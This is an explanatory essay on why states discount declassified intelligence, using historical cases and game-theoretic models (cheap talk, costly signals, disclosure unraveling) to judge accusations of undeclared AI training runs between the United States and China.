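# Why rival states discount declassified intelligence presented as evidence

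## What a declassified claim is and who has to believe it

A declassified claim is a statement of fact that a government releases from its secret intelligence, with or without the evidence behind it. For example, in 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States, and the Wilson administration gave it to American newspapers. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Nilsson (2025) credits the telegram with helping to bring the United States into the First World War and the photographs with helping President Kennedy negotiate the missiles' withdrawal.

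Other releases have met more resistance. The government that makes the claim (the releasing state) hopes to persuade, and the government whose conduct it describes (the accused state) usually calls it baseless. Neutral states, aligned with neither side, often hesitate, sometimes over claims that are true. Listeners who hesitate may be discounting the claim, which means giving it less weight than they would if it came from a disinterested and accurate source.

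The problem now faces governments that worry about artificial intelligence. A developer trains a large AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips in data centres, often for months. States could agree to limit or halt such training, and one of them could then cheat with an undeclared training run, meaning that it trains a large model without reporting it as the agreement requires. The United States and China have no such agreement yet. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need Chinese cooperation (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). In November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of their meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*,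 2026).

### From secret report to public claim

On 27 September 2023 an American intelligence agency warned the White House that Serbian forces were massing along the border with Kosovo. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, approved a request to make parts of the intelligence public. Staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, edited the details to hide how the agencies had obtained them, then sent the text for clearance to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 American intelligence agencies. Two days later the White House spokesman John Kirby told reporters on a video call that Serbia had moved up artillery, tanks and mechanised infantry. European governments added diplomatic pressure, Britain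 announced more troops for Kosovo, and within days the Serbian units were pulling back.

Policymakers start this process and choose what goes into it. By early 2024, Calabresi reports, White House officials were finding something they wanted to publish about once a week, and Sullivan let roughly two-thirds of the requests go forward. A request had to serve a strategic objective and rest on a judgement the agencies held with high confidence. Officials also learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics, because the agencies would not release whole reports. So the public sees a fragment that officials chose for a purpose. Disclosures are "always selective", Nilsson writes, and look more like manipulation when the timing suits the government's story.

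Former intelligence officials disagree about how far that purpose should govern the choice. David Gioe and Michael Morell, both former CIA officers, proposed that the director of national intelligence certify before any release that the risk to sources and methods is minimal, that the agencies have high confidence in the judgement or say where they do not, that the information is true, and that the release is reasonably likely to have its intended effect. In *The Strategic Disclosure of Intelligence Requires Stronger Guardrails*, Scott (2024), a former Australian intelligence official, objects to the last test. He argues that people trust information less when they suspect someone has tailored it to sway them, and that an agency gives them grounds for suspicion when it selects information for its effect. He would have an administration name a topic and leave the agencies to decide what a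 wider audience needs to know about it.

Officials then cut whatever could expose "sources and methods", the people, devices and techniques by which a service collects intelligence. American agencies follow a 2012 directive, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. A tearline is a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without identifying where it came from, named for a line on the page below which a reader could tear off the text and pass it on. Its wording must be consistent with the original, and the agency that produced the report must approve it. That agency may leave out anything that identifies a source, information about covert action, and material from foreign services that attached conditions to it. It normally has seven days to answer a request, or 24 hours when a threat is imminent. A tearline might go only to a police force or an allied ministry, but a text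 meant for the public must leave out the same things.

Much of what declassification removes is what a sceptic would ask for. A foreign government is not told whether a claim rests on a satellite image, an intercepted call or one resentful engineer. For warnings of threats inside the United States, however, ODNI requires agencies to grade the source as "undetermined" or "potentially credible" and to add whatever context they safely can. Such a grade reflects the agency's opinion of its source but omits most of the reasons for it.

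Releasing more intelligence is risky because an adversary who learns how a service obtained it can cut off that access. In 2019 Trump posted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian missile site, reportedly taken by a KH-11 spy satellite. The photograph let anyone inspect the evidence, but it also let foreign services judge how much detail the satellite could capture. Scott thinks this did less harm than Kennedy's disclosures over Cuba, which revealed the extent of American aerial surveillance. Officials reduce the need to expose secret sources by combining declassified intelligence with commercial satellite images and news reports, so that outsiders can check at least part of the evidence.

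Governments release intelligence in several ways. Stevenson gave a speech with pictures, and Kirby gave a briefing. In December 2024 Romania's president authorised the publication of intelligence documents describing a Russian social media campaign in favour of one presidential candidate. The constitutional court then annulled the first round of the vote. Governments also leak on purpose, by having an official hand a reporter a cleared package that the newspaper turns into a story. A government may also brief allies, or the rival itself, in private.

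Releasing intelligence too quickly can weaken a sound case. In 1983 Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, presented declassified intercepts to the Security Council and said the pilots had never questioned what the aircraft was. The White House released the material while American analysts were still working on accurate translations. Scott, drawing on the historian Calder Walton, reports that those translations indicated the Soviets believed they were tracking an American reconnaissance plane. The main accusation was true, but the false claim about the pilots damaged the agencies' credibility.

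### How far a claim should move a listener

Two quantities determine how much a listener should change its mind about a claim. The prior is the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are worn. Before the visit, she put the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The mechanic says "worn" for about 95 of every 100 cars with worn pads and about 5 of every 100 with good pads, so the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying her odds by 19 gives 19 to 4, or a chance of about 83%. A second mechanic, who earns a commission on every repair, also says "worn" for about 95 of every 100 cars with worn pads, but he says it for about 60 of every 100 with good pads. His likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so if he tells her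 the same thing, she should raise her estimate from 20% to only about 28%. She can discount his claim without thinking he is lying, because he would probably have said the same thing if her pads were good.

Suppose another driver bought new pads last month and puts the chance that they are worn at 2%. He visits the mechanic without the commission, hears "worn", and also ends up at 28%. Someone who saw only that figure could not tell the two drivers apart. But the woman who met the commission-earning mechanic needs an opinion from somebody with nothing to sell, whereas the man already has one and needs to look at the pads. Strictly speaking, only she is discounting the message. He gives it full weight and remains doubtful because his prior was so low.

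A government can doubt a declassified claim because it distrusts the intelligence service reporting it, because it finds the claim itself hard to believe, or both. For example, a neutral state may distrust a service's report of a secret training run even if it finds such a run quite plausible.

### Three kinds of claim

Who most needs to believe a declassified claim depends on whether it accuses a rival, accuses somebody else, or warns about the technology. American officials release secrets to deter rivals, work with allies and inform public debate, according to Just Security's *Disclosing Secrets*, an article on a 2024 speech by Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence. A single release may serve all three aims, and once a claim is public, nobody can restrict it to its intended audience.

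The first kind of claim is a direct accusation, in which the releasing state announces that another state broke a rule, perhaps by conducting an undeclared training run. The accused government already knows the truth if it ordered the run, or if it has checked and found there was none. It can learn from the announcement only how much the releasing state has found out, or thinks it has. When Kirby announced in 2023 that Serbian tanks were near the Kosovo border, the Serbian government already knew. Other governments, which had not been paying much attention to Kosovo, did learn something, and their reaction put pressure on Serbia. A direct accusation is therefore aimed mainly at third countries, and in a dispute over AI the neutral ones would matter most. They would find the claim harder to judge than European governments did in 2023, because outsiders can see tanks near a border more easily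 than they can tell what a computation is for.

The exception arises when a company has hidden something from its own government. In July 2026 American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of "distilling" its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the output of the more advanced American model. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had illegal access to advanced American chips, according to *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, a Reuters report published by CTV News. Chinese ministers may not know how Moonshot's managers trained their model, in which case they could learn something new from an accusation against the firm.

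When the accusation is against a third party, the rival does not already know whether it is true. In late December 2023, for example, the White House released intelligence that Iran had supplied the Houthi movement in Yemen with drones and cruise missiles for attacks on ships, a claim that governments other than Iran's had to judge for themselves. The AI counterpart would be an American statement to China that a laboratory in some other country was training a model in breach of an agreement both had signed. Chinese officials would have no conduct of their own to defend, and they could have their own intelligence service investigate. The rival can update in the ordinary sense here. It starts out unsure whether the claim is true, and a good enough message can shift its view, although it would be slower to say so if it were allied with the accused country.

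In a danger finding, the releasing state asserts that a kind of training is dangerous in itself and relies on its own secret tests as proof. Governments are beginning to produce evidence of this type. An American executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several departments to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI. An American official who wanted to warn the world about a model might have to declassify the test results first.

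The rival is the main audience for a danger finding, because its laboratories are the ones that would have to stop. It therefore has an obvious reason to ask whether the releasing state would issue the same warning if the danger were imaginary. Chinese commentators were blunt in voicing this kind of suspicion when Amodei and other American executives called for slower progress in September 2026. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). An opinion piece on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), likened the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest murdered. Its author, Li Yuhua, expected a joint slowdown to rely on model testing,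 the monitoring of computing power and outside verification, all on American standards, and to limit how far China could catch up.

Those executives were arguing in public and cited no secret intelligence. A declassified finding would meet the same suspicion and give doubters less to examine. The suspicion also exists in the United States. Capelouto (2026) reported in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the American technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars.

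A finding that a technology is dangerous has one advantage over an accusation. It concerns how the technology behaves, so the rival's own scientists could in principle check it by repeating the test. But they would need the method, which may be what the releasing state most wants to keep secret.

### Disbelief, denial and refusal to act

News reports often have a government "rejecting" a claim, and the word blurs what the government thinks, what it says and what it does.

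Disbelief is a private state of mind in which the listener has heard the claim and still thinks it improbable. In late 2021, for example, French and German officials doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Outsiders usually see only public statements, and a public denial is poor evidence of what a government believes. On 23 April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale". *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied a day later that there was no evidence. A government would say that whether it was innocent or guilty, so the likelihood ratio of the denial is close to 1, and a neutral state should learn almost nothing from it.

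A government can also believe a claim and do nothing. Western states had intelligence about Russia's moves against Ukraine in 2014 that could have supported a faster and more united response. Nilsson attributes their slow response to political unwillingness, which he says an early public account backed by intelligence might have overcome. If he is right, releasing intelligence can matter even when nobody doubts the facts, because it makes inaction harder to defend. Releases do not always work, however, and North Korean arms transfers to Russia went ahead even though the United States had spent months publishing intelligence to prevent them.

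Chinese reactions to warnings about AI look more like refusal to act than like disbelief. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China's minister of state security published an essay naming six principal risks from AI on the same weekend as Amodei's proposal, while Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down. One risk was a threat to the security of the country's political regime, a different concern from the runaway systems that worry American executives. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article closer to the American concern, warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down either, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy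 in it.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, argued against slowing down, saying "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. Stronger evidence of danger might change which rules he favours without making him more willing to support a halt.

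## Theory: why an accusation from an interested state carries little weight

A government that would gain from slowing its rival's AI programme has a reason to accuse the rival whether or not the accusation is true. Other governments know this and discount its accusations accordingly. Game theorists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome, and what such a speaker can do to be believed.

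### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if sending it does the sender no direct harm, whether it is true or false. Most accusations that officials make from a podium are close to cheap talk. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both.

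In the simplest version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver thinks every value is equally likely. Suppose the number measures how dangerous a rival's training programme is, and the receiver is a neutral state deciding how severely to restrict its dealings with that rival, on the same scale. The neutral state wants the restriction to match the danger. The accuser wants it to be higher than the danger by a fixed amount b, the accuser's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual restriction and the one it wants.

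Precise reports cannot last under these conditions. If b is 0.1 and the neutral state believes every number it hears, an accuser who knows the danger is 0.5 will report 0.6. The neutral state will learn to subtract 0.1, the accuser will add more to compensate, and soon the numbers will convey no information.

A cruder message can survive. Let the accuser say only "low" or "high", with a cutoff c between the two. A neutral state that hears "low" knows that the danger lies between 0 and c, and chooses the middle of that range, c/2. If it hears "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. An accuser who knows that the danger is exactly c must be indifferent between the two words, or it would start using the other one. Its preferred restriction, c + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two that it can bring about:

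c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, and so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The neutral state answers "low" with a restriction of 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. An accuser at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) extends the indifference condition to any number of messages in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT.

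The alarming message is the vaguer of the two, because it covers 70% of the range, and it gets vaguer as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.2 the cutoff falls to 0.1, and "high" moves the neutral state only from 0.5, its choice without any message, to 0.55. At 1/4 the cutoff reaches zero, so the accuser would say "high" in every case and the neutral state would learn nothing. A third message, which would allow finer distinctions, becomes possible only when the bias is below 1/12, according to the general formula restated in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025).

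Stronger wording does not make an accusation more credible. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) remarks that the sender in the model could use the names of football teams as messages, since a word's meaning depends only on how the sender uses it. If officials say "grave" whenever they would once have said "serious", listeners will learn to take "grave" to mean what "serious" used to mean.

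Habits can also prevent communication. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that every cheap talk model has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative. This can happen even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

People seem to communicate somewhat better than the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages carried more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Foreign ministries have more practice at being suspicious than experimental subjects do, so their behavior may be closer to the theory.

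### What bias means between AI rivals

The bias b measures how far two governments would disagree about what to do if they knew the same facts. An ally that worries about AI slightly more than the neutral state does has a small bias, so the neutral state can learn a lot from the ally's warnings. By contrast, a country competing for the lead in AI gains when its rival falls behind, even if the rival's training run was harmless or never took place.

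If the gain is modest beside the accuser's other interests, such as keeping trade open, the model applies with a moderate b. If the gain outweighs all those interests, the accuser wants the harshest restriction at every level of danger, and no value of b describes that preference. Sobel shows that cheap talk then conveys nothing, because the accuser would send whichever message produced the harshest restriction, and listeners could not infer the level of danger from it.

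A neutral state cannot observe another government's bias and has to estimate it. Li Yuhua complained on Huxiu that a joint slowdown on American terms would limit how far China could catch up, which amounts to estimating that the American bias is large. Even if an American official sincerely thinks the bias is small, listeners will weigh the official's words by their own estimate of it.

An accuser that always wants more pressure may still be believable when it makes comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but earns the same from either and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a neutral state might trust an accuser about which of two data centres inspectors should visit first, even if it doubts there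 is wrongdoing at either. Wolitzky notes that this credibility is fragile, because even a slight preference for one option would give the speaker a reason to misstate the comparison.

### When a cost persuades

An accuser can try to go beyond cheap talk by sending a costly signal, an act that persuades because it is harder for a false claimant than for a truthful one. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in the 1970s with a model of education. In *Lecture 3*, Wolitzky (2024) presents a version in which employers cannot see how productive a worker is and pay whatever they expect the worker to produce. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but it is harder for less productive workers.

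Suppose one worker produces 1 and another produces 2, and earning a certain diploma takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for the first worker and 0.5 for the second. Employers pay 2 to anyone with the diploma and 1 to anyone without it, so the diploma raises either worker's pay by 1. That raise only offsets the less productive worker's effort, which leaves no reason to study, but it exceeds the more productive worker's effort, so that worker studies. Employers can then use the diploma to tell the two apart.

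If the diploma cost both workers 0.5, both would get it, and if it cost both 1.5, neither would. Employers couldn't tell the workers apart in either case. Both workers gain equally from the higher wage, so the diploma can separate them only if it costs them different amounts. People who call an act a costly signal often show only that it was costly. They also need to show that it would have cost a liar more, and that the listener could see this.

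Strictly, a signal's credibility depends on its cost relative to what the sender gains from being believed. Sobel observes that firms can sometimes signal quality simply by "burning money" on advertising. A signal that costs two claimants the same can still distinguish the truthful one from the false one if the truthful one has more to gain. A government that has really found a dangerous training run may care more about stopping it than a government that invented one would care about delaying a competitor. But a listener who doubts the danger has no particular reason to assume this.

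Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two types of costly signal in foreign policy. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff.

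These signals concern resolve, meaning whether a state will do what it threatens. They do not establish whether a declassified claim is true, because a government can show great resolve over a false one. If the United States imposed ruinously expensive sanctions over an alleged training run, it would show that its leaders badly wanted the run stopped, or wanted China weakened. Even a signal that ruled out lying would reveal only what the accuser believes, since a government that had sincerely misread its intelligence would send the same signal as one that had read it correctly.

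### Four costs a releasing state could accept

Exposing an intelligence source looks like a good signal because it damages the state's ability to collect more intelligence. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, writing for Good Authority in 2019, compare releases that did such damage with releases that did not. Kennedy accepted considerable damage to American collection when he released the Cuban photographs. In June 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of conducting nuclear tests but gave no evidence, and Russia's foreign ministry called the charge "absolutely groundless".

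Disclosure, however, hurts an honest government more than a lying one, because the honest government has a real source to lose, while the liar can invent an informant and lose nothing. Other states also cannot easily see the loss. Scholars know what the United States lost by the Cuban release because the American government later declassified memos about it. The release left out the most sensitive source. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States and Britain were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer whose role became public only afterwards.

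The photographs persuaded people because they were hard to fake and anyone could look at them. Sobel distinguishes costly signals from this kind of evidence, which he calls verifiable information, a message that only a truthful sender can send. A pianist, for example, can prove that she plays well by playing. By this standard, the strength of a release depends on how hard it would have been to produce if the claim were false, regardless of the damage to the source. Sometimes a government damages a source and still persuades few people. In 2019 the American military released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker. Even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and nothing corroborated the American interpretation.

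Damage to reputation does fall more heavily on liars, because a false claim is more likely to be disproved later. A government that wants to be believed next time therefore risks more by making one. But it loses reputation only if somebody discovers the truth, so lying is worthwhile whenever the gain is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss that exposure would bring. If outsiders have a 10% chance of ever establishing whether a training run took place, the loss of reputation must be more than ten times the gain to deter a false accusation. A government that nobody trusts has less to lose, and a leader about to leave office may not care about the loss.

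A penalty for error would make the loss larger and more certain. Suppose an accuser gains 100 units from being believed until inspectors report. It leaves a deposit with a third party and loses it if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose also that inspectors miss 20% of real runs and wrongly report one in 5% of cases where there was none. A truthful accuser then loses its deposit 20% of the time, and a false accuser loses it 95% of the time. Any deposit between about 105 and 500 units makes false accusations unprofitable and leaves true ones worth making. The penalty could instead be political, such as a prior promise to lift certain export controls if the inspectors find nothing.

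Above 500 units, truthful governments would keep quiet too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) finds a similar window in a model of two groups that fear each other. Hostile groups imitate reassurance when it costs too little, and nobody offers it when it costs too much. In the same model, a very small difference in cost between friendly and hostile senders is enough to make otherwise worthless messages partly informative. So a deposit can be of some use without being perfectly calibrated.

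Some experimental evidence supports deposits in particular. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's. The signaller will pay "installment costs" in the future whatever happens, while it pays "reducible costs" now and can recover them by doing what it said. In Quek's experiments, all four types raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. An accuser's deposit would be a reducible cost, since the accuser gets it back if inspectors confirm the claim. However, Quek was studying whether people keep their word, and an accuser can't act to make a claim about the past true.

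Finally, a state that releases intelligence could open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. If the United States accused China of an undeclared training run, inspections of American data centres would be about equally burdensome whether the accusation was true or false, so offering them would be no evidence of what happened in China. But it might reduce the accuser's bias. If American laboratories were subject to the same limits and checks as Chinese ones, the United States would gain less from a Chinese slowdown and have less reason to invent a violation.

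The offer does provide evidence about the accuser's own conduct. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that a state pursuing a hostile policy behind a cooperative front has to monitor its officials and restrict what they tell each other, which makes the policy less effective. The harder concealment is, the more an outsider can conclude from the absence of hostile signs. Opening its data centres would be much more awkward for an American government that was hiding its own undeclared run than for one that was not.

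When a state warns that a kind of training is dangerous, opening its sites to inspection is a stronger signal if it also halts that training. A government that believes the warning loses little by stopping, whereas one that invented the danger gives up models it wants. Foreign inspectors can confirm that the training has stopped. A halt would answer Ma Jihua's complaint, that American companies want others to slow down while they keep running, more directly than another declassified test result could. It would not answer Li's complaint, because the leader in a race has a selfish reason to freeze everyone in place, and Chinese officials could still suspect that the aim was to preserve an American lead.

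### If secrets go out of date faster

Governments may be starting to lose less by releasing intelligence. A formal model from an academic conference in June 2026 treats "official public intelligence disclosure" as a decision that weighs gains against losses over time. Riemer's *Official public intelligence disclosure as a tool of foreign policy* uses the same term for authorised releases that aim to deter or compel other states, or to win legitimacy for a policy. In the 2026 model, a government loses less by revealing a collection method that will soon stop working, so governments should disclose more often where technology changes quickly. The 2026 study compared the model with historical cases from 1950 to 2022 and concluded that decisions to disclose follow predictable patterns.

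Sacrificing an intelligence method never distinguished true claims from false ones, so a government should lose little credibility when the method it reveals would have been useful for only six more months. It would lose more if sacrifice were the reason listeners believed Kennedy. Releases could even become more convincing if officials who worry less about protecting a method let the public see more of the intelligence it produced.

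Officials may become less selective when releases do less damage to their sources. They had reason to save a release for important cases that they were sure of when it could end ten years of good reporting. If they would lose only a few months of access, they have less reason to hold back doubtful claims. Suppose that, both before and after this change, a government makes a claim 90% of the time when the event has happened, but the chance that it makes one when nothing has happened rises from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of its claims then falls from 9 to 3.

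Some modern methods also lose their value when revealed. Carnegie and Carson note that cyber capabilities can become unusable very soon after a government discloses them. An intrusion into a laboratory's network might be short-lived but still be an intelligence service's only way to observe the training inside, so officials would guard it closely for as long as it lasted.

### Claims against interest and friendly messengers

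A biased accuser is easiest to believe when it says something it would rather not say. This is why "low" is the more precise message in the two-message model, and Wolitzky writes that a sender who is biased upwards can credibly "confess" that the true value is as low as it can be. If American officials spent months voicing suspicion of a Chinese data centre and then announced that they had been wrong, few governments would suspect a trick. Neutral states can ask whether the speaker loses by making a given statement about AI. A warning about a training method should count for more from a Chinese laboratory that uses the method than from an American competitor.

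The same reasoning applies to mediators, and it challenges the assumption diplomats often make that a mediator should be impartial. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models a mediator who advises one side about whether its opponent will fight. A mediator who favours the opponent will always say yes, to extract concessions. One who cares only about avoiding war will also always say yes, because frightened parties make concessions, which prevent wars. The listener can believe the warning only if it comes from a mediator on its own side, who would have told it if the opponent were weak.

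In a 2002 draft of the article, Kydd compares two cases. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. According to Haig, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was correct, but Haig sympathized with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so its warning of a NATO ground invasion was credible. The comparison is suggestive, but NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks by then, so Milošević may have needed less persuading than Galtieri.

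Applied to AI, Kydd's argument suggests that China would more readily accept a claim about a third country's training run from a government that shares Chinese interests, or from its own intelligence service. It also suggests a problem with leaving the judgement to a neutral organisation. An organisation that cared only about stopping dangerous training would have a motive to endorse doubtful warnings, even if it favoured neither the United States nor China. Accused states would have more reason to trust an organisation that also stood to lose from false alarms.

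### A worked example

An accusation is weaker evidence when the accuser would gain from making it whether or not it is true. Suppose a neutral state puts the chance of an undeclared training run at 10%. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real run and 900 would not. The accuser makes an accusation in 90% of the real cases, which produces 90 true accusations. Because it gains from accusing, it also does so in 60% of the other cases, which produces 540 false ones. Only 90 of the 630 accusations are true, so hearing one should raise the neutral state's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

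The rival state would learn more from this accuser's silence than from its accusation. The accuser stays quiet in 10 of the real cases and 360 of the others, so if it says nothing, the rival's estimate of the chance that the case is real should fall to just under 3%.

Now suppose the accuser becomes more careful and makes an accusation in only 10% of the cases without a run. There are then 90 false accusations and 90 true ones, and the estimate rises to 50%, even though the accuser detects no more runs than before and has released no more evidence. For the estimate to rise, the neutral state must have some way of knowing that the accuser now makes fewer false accusations. The false accusations include honest mistakes as well as lies, so penalties that deter lying would bring down only part of the 60%. Reducing the mistakes would require better analysis.

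The neutral state could also seek other evidence. Suppose inspectors have a check that is positive in 80% of cases with a run and 5% of cases without one. Among the original 630 accusations, it would confirm 72 of the 90 true ones and wrongly confirm 27 of the 540 false ones. A positive result therefore raises the estimate from 14% to about 73%, and a negative result lowers it to about 3%. An estimate of 14% would hardly justify sanctions, but it might well justify sending the inspectors. Even a heavily biased accuser can therefore be useful if its claims lead to a check.

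These figures assume that the inspectors' errors are independent of the accuser's. If the inspectors only re-examined the accuser's satellite images, whatever misled the accuser would probably mislead them too. They would then confirm far more than 5% of the false accusations, and a positive result would add much less to the 14%.

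## Theory: how withheld evidence and past errors lower belief

Besides an accuser's motives, a listener can consider the evidence offered and the accuser's track record. When the accuser is an intelligence service, the listener sees only part of each, because the service keeps most of its evidence secret and outsiders never learn whether many of its claims were true.

### Why hidden evidence looks weak

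Under some conditions, a person trying to persuade others has to show them everything, even unfavourable evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently reached this result for sellers. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If showing the data is free and the customer can tell when he is withholding some, the customer assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to show them all.

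Suppose a releasing state has a file on a suspected training run. The file's strength is the probability of a run that a neutral state would settle on after reading the whole file. Beforehand, the neutral state thinks every strength from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If releasing states never showed their files, the neutral state would put the probability of a run at the average, 50%, so a state with a stronger file would gain by showing it. Once all such states do so, a hidden file must have a strength between 0% and 50%, and the neutral state's estimate falls to 25%. States with files stronger than 25% then gain by showing them, the estimate falls to 12.5%, and so on until only worthless files stay hidden. Economists call this process unraveling.

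Agencies sometimes have good reasons to keep strong evidence secret, so a neutral state cannot dismiss an accusation just because it comes without proof.

### Honest reasons to withhold

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling stops partway when everyone knows that disclosure is costly. Suppose that showing the file would expose a source, and that the government considers this as bad as losing 35 percentage points of the neutral state's belief. Let t be the strength at which it is indifferent between showing the file and hiding it. Weaker files stay hidden and average t/2, so

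t − 35 = t/2, and so t = 70.

Governments show only files stronger than 70%, and a neutral state that sees no file puts the probability at 35%. A government with a 60% file gets 35 by hiding it and only 25 by showing it, after subtracting the loss from disclosure. If it hides the file, the neutral state treats it the same as a government hiding a 5% file, and so greatly underestimates the stronger file and overestimates the weaker one. The government with the 60% file cannot correct this by announcing that its evidence is excellent but too sensitive to show, because the government with the 5% file can announce the same thing.

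Hiding evidence is more suspicious when showing it would do less harm to the government that holds it. If disclosure does 10 points of harm, the government hides only files below 20%, and a neutral state that sees nothing lowers its estimate to 10%. It therefore makes sense to ask how much harm showing each missing piece of evidence would have done. A government that alleges a secret data centre but will not give the location has a poor excuse if commercial satellites could photograph the site anyway. It has a better excuse for withholding an engineer's account of what the chips are computing. It could reduce the harm by showing that account in private to someone both sides trust, and refusing to do even that should count against it more than refusing to publish.

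Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unraveling also stops when listeners are unsure whether the evidence exists. Suppose that showing a file is free again, but half of all releasing states have no file. If the neutral state knew that a government had no file, its estimate would stay at 50%. Because it can't tell, governments with weak files can pretend to have none. When the neutral state sees no file, its estimate, t, is therefore the average of 50% for governments without a file and t/2 for governments hiding one, weighted by how common each group is. Solving for t gives about 41%, and every government with a file weaker than that hides it.

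This doubt is a particular problem with evidence that contradicts an accusation. An American agency might have electricity records suggesting that a Chinese data centre was only serving ordinary customers, and a neutral state would not know to ask for them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former American attorney general, whose motives as a witness were still unclear ten years later. His listeners had to judge both how much he knew and whether he was being candid.

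A sender may also keep quiet because it does not know what its audience wants, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes. For instance, an accuser that had tapped a neutral country's cables might not know whether the recording would convince that country or infuriate it.

### Selected and forged evidence

A government that does release evidence chooses which parts to release. In one version of Milgrom's game, the salesman reports whatever helps his case most and withholds the rest. This selection can remove most of the value of the evidence, even when it is genuine.

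Suppose analysts examine ten indicators of a secret training run, such as chip deliveries, electricity use and the movements of senior engineers. Each indicator independently points towards a run in 70% of cases with a run and 30% of cases without one. The government then publishes three that point towards a run. If the analysts had examined only those three, the likelihood ratio would be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, and a neutral state with a prior of 10% should raise its estimate to 59%. But a government that can pick from ten will find at least three favourable indicators in almost every case with a run and in 62% of cases without one, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6 and the estimate should rise to 15%.

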